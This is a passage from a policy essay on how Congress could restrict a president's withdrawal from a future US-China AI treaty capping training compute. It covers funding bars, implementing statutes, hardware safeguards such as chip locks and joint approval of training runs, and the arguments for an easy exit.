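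A funding bar like the one in Section 1250A pressures officials as well as the president, because the Antideficiency Act makes it an offence to knowingly violate such a bar. But the threat of prosecution is not very strong. In 2014, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had broken the act by moving five Guantanamo prisoners to Qatar without the 30 days' notice Congress required, and no official faced charges. Funding bars in annual spending laws also expire unless Congress renews them.

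Congress has more power over expensive projects that follow an exit than over the exit itself. For example, Congress could have refused to pay for the missile defences that Bush left the ABM Treaty to build. Withholding money would do little to restrain AI development, because private companies pay for the largest training runs.

Advance authority to sue would let lawyers for the House or Senate go to court as soon as a president gave notice of withdrawal, without waiting for a vote. Congress should give that authority to each chamber as a whole rather than to individual members. In *Raines v. Byrd*, the Supreme Court held that the members of Congress who sued lacked standing, even though the law they challenged expressly allowed any member to sue.

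The same law sent appeals straight to the Supreme Court, which decided *Raines* less than six months after the members filed their case. A similar fast track would be quick enough for an AI treaty that requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, but it might be too slow for one that requires only four months.

### A law that outlives the treaty

Implementing legislation can preserve much of what an agreement achieved, although it does not stop a president from withdrawing. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed an implementing act that makes it a federal crime to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon. If a president withdrew from the convention, a company that made nerve gas for sale would still be breaking the law, but the convention's inspectors would no longer have an international right to visit American factories.

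An AI statute could similarly make it a crime to train a system above the agreed limit. A president who wanted American companies to exceed that limit would then have to leave the treaty and also persuade Congress to repeal the law. Congress would need to draft the statute carefully, because some statutes lapse when the related agreement ends. The extradition statute's provisions on surrendering people accused of crimes abroad, for instance, apply "only during the existence of any treaty" with the country concerned. Galbraith suggests that Congress state plainly that a law will survive withdrawal.

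The law should also rest on a power that Congress has without the treaty. A law that Congress could justify only as a way of carrying out a treaty might be open to challenge once the treaty ended. Carol Anne Bond, who was convicted under the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty for spreading chemicals on a rival's door handle, argued that Congress had no power to punish such a local crime. The Supreme Court avoided that question in 2014 by ruling that the law did not cover what she had done. An AI training law should be safer, because Congress can use its power over commerce to regulate companies that sell their products across the country.

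The greater danger is that a president stops enforcing the law. In 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a statute that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and American app stores restored the app after receiving written assurances. An AI company might accept similar assurances, but it would risk prosecution under the next administration, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. A pardon would remove that risk only for training the company had already done.

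### Safeguards in other countries and in the chips

Domestic laws leave the decision to withdraw with Americans, but the stronger measures that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft would give other countries some control over what happens after an exit. The United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's large chip clusters. They could require new chips to have locks that need regular approval from several governments, or put important data centres in countries that could seize them.

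*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower form of shared control. The chips for a large training run would start only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic signature. A country that left could keep using its chips for other purposes, but it could not start a large run without the others' approval.

| Safeguard | What would happen if the United States left | Status |
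|---|---|---|
| Mutual kill switches | China could permanently shut down American clusters | Proposed, with off-switches still in research |
| Chips that need renewed licences | Other members could refuse approval until the chips stopped working | Proposed, with the locks still in research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Other members could refuse to sign | Proposed |
| Data centres in third countries | The host could confiscate or destroy them | Proposed, but feasible with existing technology |
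| Benefits delivered in stages | Other members could withhold the remaining benefits | Common in diplomacy, but not yet part of any AI agreement |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places hardware off-switches and on-chip compute meters in the research and development stage. The methods closest to use mostly monitor chips or help officials enforce rules by administrative means. Many ordinary chips already have secure areas that protect data from tampering, but these do not give a foreign government a reliable way to stop a training run.

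Rival governments would also have to trust the mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip, report on the chip's activity and enforce agreed rules. Either government might suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. One answer is to give each device two security processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Both processors would need a casing that neither side could open unnoticed, perhaps with one country's casing inside the other's.

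Inspectors would then have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose randomly selecting about one in a thousand finished devices for detailed testing. If a cheating country slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. Chips that governments and companies already own would lack the mechanism, so an agreement would have to track those too.

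Even a technical lock that worked perfectly would struggle to win support in Washington. A kill switch would let China shut down American data centres at any time, including during a crisis over Taiwan. Using it might also cut off hospitals' and banks' AI services along with the forbidden training. The United States would have the same power over China, but many senators would find little reassurance in that. Joint approval of new training runs looks easier to accept, because a refusal would leave existing services running.

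Placing data centres abroad needs less new technology and has a rough precedent. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran did not get back the enriched uranium it had sent abroad under the agreement. But the safeguard would do little if American companies kept enough chips at home for a large training run. A host country would also gain leverage over both powers, which would have to trust it not to favour one of them or use the chips itself.

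Reciprocal steps need less trust because neither side gives up much at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with a joint US-Chinese declaration and a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their data centres every year and notify each other before major training runs. They would test verification methods before accepting a binding cap. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but there is no sign that they have agreed to exchange information about training runs.

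Carrying out an agreement in stages limits what a partner loses if a president leaves early, since the partner can stop at the same point. It also gives a president a reason to stay if major benefits are still to come. Finke imagines raising a computing cap gradually as the risks fall, so a country that stayed could expect to train larger systems later with its rivals' consent. That incentive would fail if a president thought the country could gain more by racing immediately.

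### The case for an easy exit

Countries are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. Finke argues that this matters especially for AI, because governments' views of its risks and benefits are likely to change faster than in other fields. In his ranking of the qualities a condition for relaxing the cap should have, accurately tracking the danger comes first and preserving sovereignty second.

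The coffee agreement of 1962 shows how a fixed-term commitment can bring in reluctant countries. It set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. Koremenos explains that a fixed term solved the dispute because everyone knew they would renegotiate. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the 1962 and 1983 agreements. The United States disliked cartels but wanted to support Latin American economies during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused a permanent agreement.

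An AI cap could raise a similar dispute. China would have reason to refuse a cap that preserved the American lead indefinitely, and the United States would object to one that let China catch up. Koremenos's research suggests that a fixed term works best when the parties cannot predict the effects of cooperating, as is the case with AI. The United States might be more likely to keep a five-year commitment than a permanent one that it came to regret after two years.

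Voters may also choose a president who has promised to leave. A cap on AI would affect jobs, prices, medical research and national defence, so it could easily become an election issue. It seems undemocratic for an old law to keep the country in a treaty that a new president won an election by opposing. This objection is strongest against a rule like the one in Section 1250A, under which 41 senators could block an exit.

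But voters elect Congress too, and a president with broad support for leaving an agreement can ask Congress to approve the withdrawal. A presidential election is also rarely a vote on one treaty. A candidate might win because of inflation even if most voters want to keep a limit on AI.

New facts could make an agreement obsolete. Researchers might learn how to train powerful systems safely, in which case the cap would needlessly hold back useful technology. Or better algorithms might make training runs below the cap dangerous. Members could respond to either discovery by changing the limit, without anyone leaving. Finke discusses asking a council of experts whether the danger had fallen. But a government that couldn't get the other members to agree to a change would still want to be able to withdraw.

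Much of the case for easy exit is an argument against banning withdrawal, not against delaying it. A law that requires a president to give reasons, consult Congress and wait 120 days still lets an elected president leave. During the wait, partners could offer changes, intelligence agencies could check claims of cheating, and Congress could hold hearings. For a treaty with a long notice period, the wait might do the country very little harm.

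For AI, even a short delay could put the United States at a disadvantage. If American developers are only about seven months ahead, a president who has evidence of a secret Chinese training run will not want to wait four months for consultation. Congress could write an exception that ended the wait early if both houses approved or if the leaders of the intelligence committees agreed that another member had broken the cap. That would be better than letting the president alone invoke the exception, since a president could then do so whenever the wait was inconvenient. A delay with such an exception seems easier to defend than a ban, although OLC rejected a simple delay in the Open Skies case.

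### Could the new Congress pass an exit limit?

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump will be president until January 2029. If he vetoed a bill limiting presidential withdrawal and every member voted on the override, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

Republicans have supported limits on a president's foreign policy before. In July 2023 the Senate voted 65 to 28, a two-thirds majority, to add the NATO provision to the defence bill. In 2017 the House voted 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2 for a law that let Congress review any decision to lift sanctions on Russia. Trump called the law seriously flawed but signed it, since Congress could have overridden a veto.

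Congress would find it harder to limit withdrawal from AI agreements than from NATO. NATO had decades of support in both parties when Congress acted, whereas the American commitments on AI are recent, vague and mostly unknown to the public. The most important ones are with China, and Republicans who distrust China may not want to make them harder to leave. Because there is no binding AI treaty, Congress could only write a general rule for future agreements, and members would be voting to restrict withdrawal from agreements they had never seen.

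Congress would most likely legislate through the annual defence authorisation act, which included both the Open Skies rule and Section 1250A. Vetoing the whole act would be risky for Trump, since Congress overrode his veto of one on 1 January 2021. A modest provision might survive, such as one requiring the president to tell Congress before closing the incident channel with China. Republicans and Democrats would probably drop a ban on leaving a future treaty during negotiations over the bill.

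Trump might accept a limit that began after he left office, because it would protect his own agreements from a successor without restricting him. Biden signed Section 1250A with about a year of his term left, when its most likely effect was to restrict the next president. Trump has so far given no public sign that he wants such a law.

In January 2027 the House could use its rules, without Trump's approval, to authorise a suit over any treaty exit that broke a statute. A new Democratic majority used its opening-day rules in January 2019 to authorise a court defence of the Affordable Care Act. Authorising a suit in advance would save time if Trump tried to leave NATO, but it would not create a new limit on leaving AI agreements.

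Congress would have much more leverage if a president brought it an AI treaty to approve. Senators could then consent only on the condition that withdrawal be delayed or limited to a list of permitted causes, and the president could not reject that condition and keep the treaty. The Senate did not use this leverage when it consented to the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, and Congress did not limit withdrawal from NATO until it passed Section 1250A 74 years later.
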